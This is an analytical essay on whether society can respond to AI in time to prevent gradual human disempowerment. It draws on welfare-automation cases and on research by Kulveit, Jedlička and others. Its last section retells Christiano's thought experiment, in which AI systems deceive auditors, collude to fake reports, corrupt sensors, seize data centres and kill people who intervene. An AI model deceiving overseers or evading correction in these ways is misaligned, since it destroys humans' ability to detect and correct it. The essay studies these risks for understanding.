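# Whether society will respond to AI in time to prevent human disempowerment

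## The question and the terms needed to state it

Human disempowerment means that people in general lose the ability to command resources or influence the outcomes that shape their lives. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the phrase used to suggest a sudden event in which an AI system outwits its makers and seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a slower route. Firms, governments and private people hand jobs and decisions to AI one at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until humans no longer control the economy, the state or the culture. Societies have ways of noticing and stopping such changes, but people disagree about whether they work quickly enough.

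In 2017 Trelleborg, a city of about 40,000 people in southern Sweden, began letting software decide on welfare payments. The city called the program Ernst and presented it as a digital co-worker. Residents met a caseworker when they first applied for financial aid, then had to reapply every month. If they reapplied online, the program compared their income and expenses with the previous month's, pulled tax and loan records from a database covering seven agencies, and granted or refused the money. It passed the file to a person if the applicant's circumstances had changed a lot. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* (2020) reports that the program handled about a third of reapplications. Decisions that could once take two days took less than a minute. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation says the program reduced administration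 and gave staff more time to help residents become independent.

Ernst was a set of fixed rules, far cruder than the AI systems of 2026. But it made a decision about people's livelihoods that an official used to make, and that is enough to raise most of the questions that better machines raise.

### Disempowerment and its lookalikes

Trelleborg's staff for benefit applications shrank from eleven to three. This loss of posts is different from disempowerment. A caseworker without a job can still vote, sue and organise, and pensioners have considerable influence in elections even though most of them have no jobs.

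Human disempowerment also differs from inequality among people. If the software had made its owners rich and the residents poor, influence would have moved from some people to others. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on this kind of concentration, while they ask about power that passes from humans altogether to AI systems. The distinction is not sharp, because if half a dozen people ran everything through AI, people in general would also have lost their influence, though to other people rather than to AI systems.

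Ordinary delegation is the hardest thing to distinguish from disempowerment, because gradual disempowerment would consist of a great many delegations. People delegate to dentists, pilots and pension funds and are mostly better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, treats deference to an AI as harmless in itself but harmful when it leads to a distorted picture of reality or to value judgements that are not really the person's own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about whole societies, arguing that handing over authority is not permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The test for any handover is therefore whether people could still take the decision back.

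From April to July 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that used 15 data points to label welfare applications as worth investigating or not. Staff made every final decision. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already revised the model once because of bias, found in the live pilot that some bias remained, including against women, and scrapped it. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page gives September 2023 as the end date. The city could reverse course easily because its caseworkers were still in place and still knew how to do the job.

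The right to overrule a machine is much less useful without the practical means to exercise it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. By that standard, a council that may legally switch off its software but employs nobody who can assess an application has already lost some control. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, described a similar situation in October 2026, when he called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts because "we just don't have the resources anymore." *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges under continuous monitoring, and that an adviser at Customs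 and Border Protection argued for keeping people in the loop. These are conference remarks, not department policy, but they show how an institution can lose the practical means of taking a decision back while keeping the legal right to do so.

Theorists have tried to say when such a loss becomes final. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise costs so much compared with continuing to use AI that no institution would rationally choose it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model, in which a society that has fully delegated a skill to AI and then loses the AI cannot recover the skill through policy alone. In the model, a perfectly reliable AI does the most damage because people never get any practice, and the suggested remedy is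 to practice without the AI, as in a fire drill. Neither work locates a threshold for any real institution, and a welfare office could presumably retrain people within a few years.

### How far it goes, and what drives it

Gradual disempowerment happens through many small replacements of people by AI and doesn't require a sudden seizure of power. It can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. In a future Trelleborg, for example, payments arrive promptly and may even be generous, but no resident or councillor has any real say in the rules. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems outbidding humans for land, energy and raw materials in an economy that looks rich on paper.

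South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a partial example of a failure over basic needs, though people wrote the rules and the automation was again simple. The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no other income. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the automated verdict as final. A bank deposit could count as income even if it was a loan, and applicants could appeal only online. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), 16 million people received the grant at the start and 5.6 million by 2022. Yet this was not disempowerment in the sense above. A think tank and a citizens' movement took the government to court, and in January 2025 the High Court struck down the rules that authorised the automated checks, though the government appealed.

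Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or a social system such as a market or state, does what people want. The definition covers both because an AI can do exactly what an agency asks while the agency increasingly fails to do what the public wants. For example, under a new law, most US states whose payment error rate for food aid reaches 6 percent will have to cover part of the cost of benefits, and several states have bought AI tools to find errors. But a finance expert points out in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore use AI that works exactly as intended to improve its score while still denying aid to families who qualify.

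The states in that example are under financial pressure from Washington. Competitive pressure is a narrower term for the penalty that firms or states suffer when they hand over less to AI than their rivals do. A Swedish city faces little of it, since few residents will move to the next town for a faster benefits office. A trading firm or an army faces much more, and cannot relieve it by slowing down on its own.

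### Three kinds of response

Regulation means binding rules on building or using AI that someone can enforce. A feedback loop is a process for noticing and reporting harm, then using that information to change what caused it. A security guarantee is a justified assurance, given in advance, that a system or an actor cannot or will not cause a specified harm.

Civil aviation has regulation, a feedback loop and a security guarantee. The regulation is certification: an airline may not carry passengers in a type of aircraft until the authorities have approved the design, and they can withdraw that approval. The feedback loop is accident investigation. Investigators recover the flight recorders, work out what happened and publish their findings to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of that type. The security guarantee is the proof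 of airworthiness required before an aircraft carries passengers. Engineers load a test airframe to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and the structure must hold for at least three seconds. They must also show by analysis that failures that would destroy the aircraft are extremely unlikely, which by convention means odds of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

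Even aircraft certification can fail. The Boeing 737 MAX had been certified when one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond to a certain fault faster than they did. The American regulator issued instructions to pilots but left the aircraft in service, grounding it only the following March, after a second crash, in Ethiopia, had killed 157. The regulators, investigators and public were still in place to learn from the crashes.

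In Trelleborg the rules were in doubt from the beginning, since nearly everyone except the city and its lawyers thought Swedish law did not let a municipality delegate decisions to a machine. The feedback loop depended on outsiders. Simon Vinge, chief economist of a trade union, asked in June 2018 how the program reached its decisions, complained to the parliamentary ombudsman in September 2019, and received some screenshots and a flow chart. A journalist, Freddi Ramel, had to go to court for the source code. A security guarantee would have meant showing before launch that the program could not refuse an eligible applicant.

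When the city did release the code, it contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, which had apparently been there since 2017. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger. This was a very small one, and it showed that the city did not know what was inside the software it used to make decisions. Michigan had a bigger warning shot. Its automated unemployment-fraud system wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years, and when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93 percent did not involve fraud. Blake reports that Michigan's newer food-aid tool only flags cases, and state officials insist that a human specialist remains responsible for each decision.

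### Two times to compare

The point of no return is the moment after which people could no longer regain their influence even if they all wanted to. The idea draws heavily on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover*, which defines it a little differently, as the day when those working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. Kokotajlo's main observation, which applies to both definitions, is that this day may come years before anything that looks like a takeover. People can also lose influence gradually rather than on a single day, in which case the "point" is a convenient simplification.

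Against it stands the response lag, the time from the first good evidence of a danger to an enforced measure that reduces it. The lag has four parts. Somebody with standing has to notice the evidence, enough people have to agree to act, somebody has to design a measure that works, and somebody has to enforce it. Counting both times from the first good evidence, society responds in time if

noticing + agreeing + designing + enforcing < time to the point of no return.

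Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar contest as a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), and concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. A comparison of times can at least be made in years, although nobody can look up the time on its right-hand side.

Past cases give some evidence about the left-hand side, the time society takes to respond. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income to calculate supposed welfare overpayments and then demanded the money back. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the pilot to April 2015. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's findings by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. *Accountability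 and justice* gives an estimate of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts raised against some 433,000 people. People had noticed the problem by 2016 at the latest, and the remedy of stopping needed almost no design, but the government took almost three more years to agree to it. The commissioner found that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and two other watchdogs had presented no real hindrance to the scheme.

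Sweden took longer to respond to a milder problem. The government ordered an inquiry into automated decisions by municipalities in January 2020, about three years after Ernst came into use. The Swedish Government's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), a bill from February of that year, proposed to allow what Trelleborg was already doing, provided that the general law on administrative procedure applied in full.

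A lag of three to five years may be tolerable or far too long, depending on how fast AI develops. Going from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI takes years in a slow takeoff and days to months in a fast one. A feedback loop needs time to complete at least one cycle, and preferably more. A fast takeoff might not leave time for that, in which case people would have to rely on rules and guarantees already in force when it began.

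As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, and operate other software, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Government offices mostly use them for simpler work. Michigan's food-aid tool, for example, checked 17,500 cases in three months. Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could run its own mines, chip factories and power plants without human labour. Today's systems depend on people for all of these. Adoption can lag far behind ability. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives only a 50 percent chance that AI will actually do half of knowledge work less than ten years after it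 becomes able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs.

The time left before the point of no return and the lag in society's response affect each other, so one cannot estimate them separately and subtract. A partial measure that slows the handover delays the point of no return and leaves more time for a better measure. But people who lose influence also lose the means to respond, which can lengthen every part of the lag, so a society that starts with ample time could still respond too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that declines in human control may be too subtle to detect before the authority is gone. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend part of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes agreement harder. They also expect a state that relies on taxes from AI to have less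 reason to listen to its citizens. Designing and enforcing a measure could also take longer if fewer officials understand the work.

When Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, most of them for good. By early 2020 the town had still not fully automated its decisions, though it is unclear whether the walkout was the reason. Staff can apply this kind of pressure only while the office needs them, so they could lose it if their work is automated.

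## How people could lose influence without an AI takeover

The social workers in Kungsbacka had some power over the town's software because the town needed social workers. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published a paper about what happens if that sort of power disappears across a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a short version for a machine-learning conference that July, called the possible result an "existential catastrophe", meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their argument has six claims:

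1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and the outcomes drift away from what people want.
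4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, the result is permanent human disempowerment, which could become absolute and even threaten people's survival.

These don't stand or fall together. Someone could accept the first four and expect nothing worse than bad politics and very rich shareholders.

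### Being needed

People exert explicit control on purpose, such as by voting out a government or refusing to buy a product. Implicit control requires no intention. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people employed, healthy and able to read, whatever it thinks of them. An employer has to offer terms that somebody will accept, and a dictator has to keep the army willing to shoot.

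Charles I governed England without a parliament for eleven years, then summoned one in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. The police, soldiers and factory militia massed in the city did not stop them. Both governments depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, even though neither the English nor the East Germans had a vote that could have forced these outcomes.

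The ability to refuse work is an important part of the influence people get from being needed. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved and treated them atrociously. People also don't always have to be useful to be treated well, since rich countries spend a great deal on citizens who will never work again. Defenders of the argument can answer that workers have reason to support pensioners, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to recognise how important implicit control is because nobody has seen a society without it. That is fair, but it also means nobody has evidence of how much this control matters compared with votes and laws.

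### The economy

Labour receives close to 60 percent of US GDP when GDP is measured as income, and consumer spending makes up close to 70 percent when it is measured as spending. Most people get most of their income from work, and firms mostly make what households will pay for, so companies depend on people both as staff and as customers.

AI would weaken the first of these ties as competitive pressure pushes firms to replace staff with cheaper software. *Who's in Charge?* predicts an earlier stage in which people working alone lose out to people working with AI assistants. If those teams are more productive, but the AI's judgements replace those of the humans in them, important work could drift away from human values while many people still have jobs, and employment figures would not show the change.

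People can lose influence without losing income. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, and AI then triples output to 300 while labour's share falls from 60 to 20 percent. Wages are still 60, so workers are on average no poorer, but their smaller share of output leaves them relatively disempowered. If labour's share falls to 10 percent, wages halve to 30. The loss could then become absolute, especially if AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy.

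As households' share of spending shrinks, firms would also adjust, making more of their sales to governments and to other firms, many of them automated. The extreme version is Andrew Critch's "production web", in which automated companies trade mainly with one another.

Wages are only one source of income, though. What people can command is roughly

wages + income from property + transfers from the state,

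and property income and transfers could grow as wages shrink. The arithmetic here favours the optimists. In the example, replacing all 60 of the original wages would take a fifth of an output of 300, and only 6 percent of an output of 1,000. Shareholders would still own the companies, and it is hard to point to the step at which they would stop owning them.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay comfortable for a long time, but they worry about what would keep the money coming. Workers can withhold their labor, whereas shareholders rely on courts to enforce ownership and on managers, perhaps AIs, to run the firm in the owners' interest. People living on transfers rely on the government's continuing willingness to pay. Share ownership is also very uneven, with the richest tenth of American households owning close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Property income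 might therefore keep some humans powerful without doing much for people in general.

Income from capital and government transfers is therefore a good answer to mass poverty, but a poorer answer to the loss of influence, because most people would depend almost entirely on the state.

### The state

A state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all three needs. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, software could do the paperwork, and an automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order, as the security forces in Leipzig could have in 1989.

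Oil states are the usual comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models read and write), cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for the government and the rulers have less reason to look after citizens. It also says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Correcting this makes the comparison more useful, because Saudi citizens are mostly comfortable but have very little say in how the kingdom is run. Their situation is close to relative disempowerment, while Venezuela's is closer to absolute disempowerment.

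Norway is a counterexample. It was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Political scientists still dispute how much oil itself affects a government, since countries differed in many other ways before they found it. Norway gives some hope that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where government revenue comes from. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government never stopped needing them. The token-tax proposal recommends that legislatures pass such taxes early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens.

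Voters could also act before the change is complete. People keep their vote when they lose their job, and a majority whose wages are collapsing has a strong reason to elect a government that will respond. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same process also affects voters, through corporate lobbying and AI's growing influence on what people read. This makes a response by voters less likely but doesn't rule it out, because mass unemployment is among the most visible harms a democracy can suffer. Voters are less likely to notice changes that leave no obvious victims, such as when officials at an agency gradually stop questioning their software's recommendations.

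Subramanyam Sahoo, in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, tries to explain why a government might miss such changes even with elections intact. Sahoo imagines AI systems that filter information to hold attention. They put vivid emergencies ahead of slow structural dangers, and institutions move money accordingly. Repeated emergencies then use up the staff and budgets that prevention needs. For example, an economist who could forecast a systemic crisis quits because such work is always interrupted. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values they were given at the start, and fewer officials remain who could contest those values. People still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, but the important choices happen earlier, in systems that humans cannot follow.

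In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. These figures are model outputs and do not describe any real institution. The argument also begins with AI systems already allocating public resources, so it assumes much of the handover it is meant to explain. Governments do sometimes protect dull, long-term work from the news cycle, as with independent central banks. Sahoo proposes similar remedies, including constitutional protection for prevention budgets and a class of major decisions that humans must deliberate over, however slowly, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it.

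### Culture

Songs, religions, jokes and political ideas have always depended on people to create them and pass them on. This somewhat limits how harmful a culture can be, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to lose believers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as AI systems write more of what people read, determine who sees it, and eventually become part of the audience. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems, or the companies running them, regardless of their effect on people.

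People may also become attached to the machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues of children living with robots designed to offer touch and warmth. Within days the children had bonded with the robots, which could not speak, and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. The study doesn't show that anyone can use such attachment to change what people believe or want.

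*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of the process. Culture shapes the values by which people govern, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics. Bad politics leads to bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts the culture further. The paper treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust within a decade of their deployment. It cites only a 2014 work for this, which is weak support for such a large claim.

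There are reasonable arguments that AI-made media would not weaken people's influence over their culture. People would still choose what to watch and read, and better tools for making propaganda are also better tools for answering it. There is no obvious reason why AI-made media would favour conflict over peace, or machines' interests over people's. If the effects became plainly bad, many people would presumably notice. These arguments are more convincing about lies and manipulation, which somebody can expose, than about a slow change in what people find normal or interesting. Cultures have always changed in that way, and it is very hard to say which changes the people living through them would have rejected if they had known where those changes would lead.

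### AI that does as it is told

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment even if developers make every AI faithful to its user and developer. People would voluntarily give the systems more and more power in a vicious cycle, and Mowshowitz doubts that humans would survive the result for long.

An AI that does what its user asks can still do harm if the user has a bad incentive, as with the states trying to lower their error rates on food aid. A gambling company already earns a lot from people who cannot stop. If it uses AI to raise revenue, the AI may find those people sooner and keep them playing longer than a marketing department could. A human employee might have objected to the plan or leaked it to a newspaper. The claim that AI will make existing faults worse rests on this reasoning, which applies even to AI that isn't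 very advanced, as long as a rule or a market rewards the wrong thing. On its own, though, this is a kind of harm that regulators have dealt with before.

AI that obeys its users could also help people keep their influence. A capable AI adviser could warn its user that a new contract gives away important rights, draft a complaint, find thousands of others with the same contract and negotiate for all of them. Ordinary people lose many disputes because they are scattered and poorly informed, and AI could help a great deal with both problems.

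Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual AI systems with their makers' intentions is not enough. A tenants' association with excellent advice will still lose if the landlord, the court and the council need nothing from tenants and so have no reason to give way. This reply is sound for a late stage, but earlier on people would have votes, wages and the ability to strike as well as good advisers. The outcome then depends largely on whether they get AI as good as the systems that firms and governments use, and whether they use it to defend their position before that position weakens.

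### Why one system may not rescue another

Societies usually use one system to correct another. Governments regulate markets, journalists criticize governments, and consumers boycott firms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections become unreliable when the correcting system is also drifting away from human interests. They point to the tobacco industry, which bought influence in politics and culture as well as in the cigarette market.

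Redistribution best illustrates the difficulty. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a good income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now live on money from the state they used to fund, so the economic remedy has removed one of their sources of influence over the government. If a later government cuts the payments, they can vote and protest, but they have no labour to withhold and pay little of the tax.

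Alaska has tried a small version of this. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil money. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor vetoed about half of the payout, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full dividends. So the state could halve the payment without recipients' consent, but they could still make it a deciding issue in an election. Alaska also remains a democracy even though it has no state income tax and so doesn't rely on taxing wages. However, the US constitution and federal courts help protect its elections, and a world made up entirely of such states would have no similar outside protection.

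Connections between systems can correct distortions as well as reinforce them. An AI company can use its profits to buy political influence, but those profits can also provoke a politician to campaign against it. In South Africa, a court threw out rules on automated grants that another branch of the state had written. Kulveit and colleagues say that distortions in different systems "may be mutually reinforcing", which is hard to dispute. But their conclusion also requires reinforcement to outweigh correction in most places and for a long time, and they support this with plausible stories and very little evidence.

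Later papers have not settled how the spiral would begin. *Memetic Capture* calls culture the entry point, while Sahoo calls policy myopia the primary mechanism. Neither tests its answer against the other's. A government that wanted to interrupt the process could learn from these papers to act early, but not whether to start with the media, the budget or the tax code.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

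Sienicki and Sienicki score how much influence people have at a given moment from 0 to 1, and they treat the chance that people lose it for good separately. A society can score low and recover, as many countries have done after dictatorships, or score high while losing the means of recovery. Disempowerment is permanent only if the score is low and there is no realistic way to recover.

The sixth claim of Kulveit and colleagues requires that humanity as a whole be unable to recover its influence, and it is the weakest part of their argument. The earlier claims describe tendencies, which can be real and still run into obstacles, but the sixth is about where those tendencies end. The recoveries of Spain and South Korea from authoritarian rule offer limited reassurance, because those governments needed workers and a fully automated one might not. But this shows only that old remedies might fail,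 not that every remedy will. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepted that there was a problem but called it "not really an existential threat by itself".

In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis (2025), which Jedlička summarises, AI causes many harms that a society could survive one at a time. They include manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Together they weaken society's ability to recover, until they set off a chain of failures that ends in irreversible collapse.

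Society breaks down on Kasirzadeh's path, whereas in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues it may run very efficiently but stop serving people. Kasirzadeh's path would probably give more warning, since bank failures and security breaches make the news and a gradual loss of influence often doesn't. The two could also combine if a government responded to a series of crises by giving more authority to AI because it worked faster than officials.

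### People who fight back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that neither scenario includes any real politics. The only feedback loops in either scenario make matters worse, and people who lose their jobs and influence do little about it. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only in passing and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it.

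History makes such passivity look unlikely. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. People whose living depends on AI would form an opposing bloc, which could lead to open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

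Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of a technological singularity becomes strong enough to redirect the development of AI. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold after which AI transforms everything, and the social singularity could come first. In that case, predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

Resistance doesn't always work. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the looms stayed in use. Jedlička concedes that the riots had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters did much better. After almost five months on strike, they won a contract that stopped studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. They won because the studios could not do without them, which is a nearly pure case of implicit control. The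 strike therefore supports Jedlička on whether people will resist, and Kulveit and colleagues on why resistance succeeds. If both are right, much depends on whether people resist while employers and governments still need them.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. The European Union has strict AI rules and strong worker protections, China's government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. They are unlikely to hand over the same decisions to AI at the same speed. For disempowerment to become global, the countries that kept more decisions in human hands would have to hand them over too, presumably because rivals with more automation were outcompeting or threatening them. The strength of that competitive pressure is one of the main uncertainties, and Jedlička doesn't estimate it either.

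The complaint that gradual scenarios lack a mechanism is about half right. Kulveit and colleagues explain why firms, states and cultures might need people less, but not who would object, what the objectors would try or why they would fail. Jedlička identifies some of the objectors but doesn't model when they would succeed, and allows that people could lose influence for years before unrest interrupted the process. A failed revolt could even strengthen the existing order.

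### What researchers have measured

By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". The next day EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) noted that Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable, and compared their scenario with an MIT study of how companies actually use AI. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed measures of human influence, such as AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, whereas the MIT researchers studied how AI might make jobs better.

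*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance and property, retail, and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, the research team interviewed the people in charge of AI, managers and some workers, and met with more than 50 organisations. Across the companies, people were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and some customer service staff monitored a chatbot's conversations instead of having their own. The team found no significant layoffs connected with these uses and no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

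Adoption was also selective. At one large insurer, staff proposed more than 300 uses of AI in 2023, and the company adopted about 30. A technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but sent the answers with simple scripted software, because it could not predict what the model would write. Both companies chose which tasks to give to AI and withheld others, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes people will stay in charge.

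Other findings are less reassuring. Companies increasingly bought AI tools instead of building their own, so expertise was collecting in the firms that sell them. Vendors added some AI features to software that companies already used, giving neither the companies nor their staff a choice about adopting them. Hiring of junior programmers slowed, though Armstrong and Shah could not tell whether AI had caused this or employers were only anticipating its effects. They were similarly cautious about attributing the decline in customer service job advertisements to AI, since it began a year before ChatGPT came out.

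None of this measures people's influence. A worker who moves from writing letters to checking them may gain or lose bargaining power. Armstrong and Shah note that nuclear plant operators have well-paid and interesting supervisory jobs, while people who mind factory machines often earn less than other workers. The study didn't cover whether staff could refuse an AI's recommendation, how often executives followed one, or how the companies used their political influence. *Who's in Charge?* is somewhat more relevant because it examines real conversations in which people may adopt a chatbot's beliefs and values in place of their own, but it is about individuals and does not trace the effects on firms or governments.

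The sample also leans towards stability. Most of the companies were large, established industry leaders, the researchers often heard from managers instead of the staff affected, and AI agents appeared only near the end of the study. Google paid for part of the work. Armstrong and Shah say their results don't show what will happen over the next three years, and that the larger change might come from new companies that organise work completely differently. In that case, older firms' payrolls could look steady until they started losing customers, and a study like this one would detect the change late.

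People who supervise AI may not stay attentive or keep their skills. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a short summary of the research, warns that people can complete a task with AI and retain little of what they did. It suggests that employers plant occasional errors to check whether supervisors are still paying attention. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi made a related argument in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may look at each request less carefully, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to spot mistakes.

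## Scenarios in which oversight exists and still fails

An employer who worries that supervisors have stopped paying attention can plant more errors for them to catch, train them better or hire more of them. In the spring of 2021, two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, each described a world in which people make many repairs like these and still lose control of AI. These thought experiments can't show what will happen, but they are useful because they include protections that most disaster stories leave out, so readers can ask what would still have to fail.

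### A world without bad news

Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI systems might pursue badly specified goals, such as results that look good on video, until people could no longer steer society. In the second, systems that seek influence might come into open conflict with people and end up controlling the military. Christiano's 2021 story works out the first possibility in detail.

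The scenario begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, manage investments and design new AI systems. Investors are making a lot of money, and people still more or less understand what is going on. The American defence establishment has no idea what the next war would look like, but its top priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China.

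Then AI's work becomes too complicated for people to check. An engineer looking at an AI's factory design can't tell why the robots do what they do, or whether the design sacrifices safety to cut costs. So people judge AI by its results instead of its plans. Shareholders make money, customers like the products, and cities survive in war games.

Oversight fails several times because things look better than they are. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the account looks healthy until the client asks for the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it has no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city on condition that the enemy fakes messages from the city to make everything look fine.

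People fix each of these problems. They train advisers with a heavy penalty for any fraud that people discover later, so the advisers avoid schemes that somebody will eventually expose. They audit the auditors and record what happens in their offices. They check on the city by satellite, and if anyone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will show it.

Regulation works too. Before drones can rob and kidnap people on a large scale, governments introduce surveillance and bookkeeping rules that trace each attack to someone who is liable. People stay safe, but nobody understands the rules, which AI systems maintain and enforce. People don't understand the treaties between states either, but they know the treaties roughly work because nobody is dying. Governments choose protections that barely reduce their competitiveness, since forecasts show that a country that stopped the machinery on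 its own would become militarily irrelevant.

By now people are healthier and better housed than ever, but many are frightened. For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the explanations, but eventually no human can assess them. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while sceptical ones always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way a person could follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery they can't identify, and have to ask another AI whether it makes ordinary goods or weapons.

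In the end AI systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the records with favourable reports. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No alarms go off, because the systems have learned from years of correction to prevent them.

### Where correction stops

People in the story stop understanding what AI is doing quite early, but correction continues long afterwards. The drone rules, for example, keep them safe even though people can't understand the rules. Correction stops working when people can no longer tell a true warning from a false one. The attack on the sensors comes too late to have caused this failure.

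Every earlier repair depended on somebody discovering the problem, as when a client asked for their money back or a regulator looked into the fund. That gave people evidence that didn't come from the system they were checking, and they could use it in training. Adding a sensor helps only if somebody has worked out what to look for, and in the story people rely on the watchdogs' explanations for that. Once nobody can judge those explanations, extra cameras and heavier penalties just make AI better at avoiding reports, because it is now penalized for complaints instead of harm. People might still be able to switch everything off at that stage, but they would have no reason they could trust for doing so.

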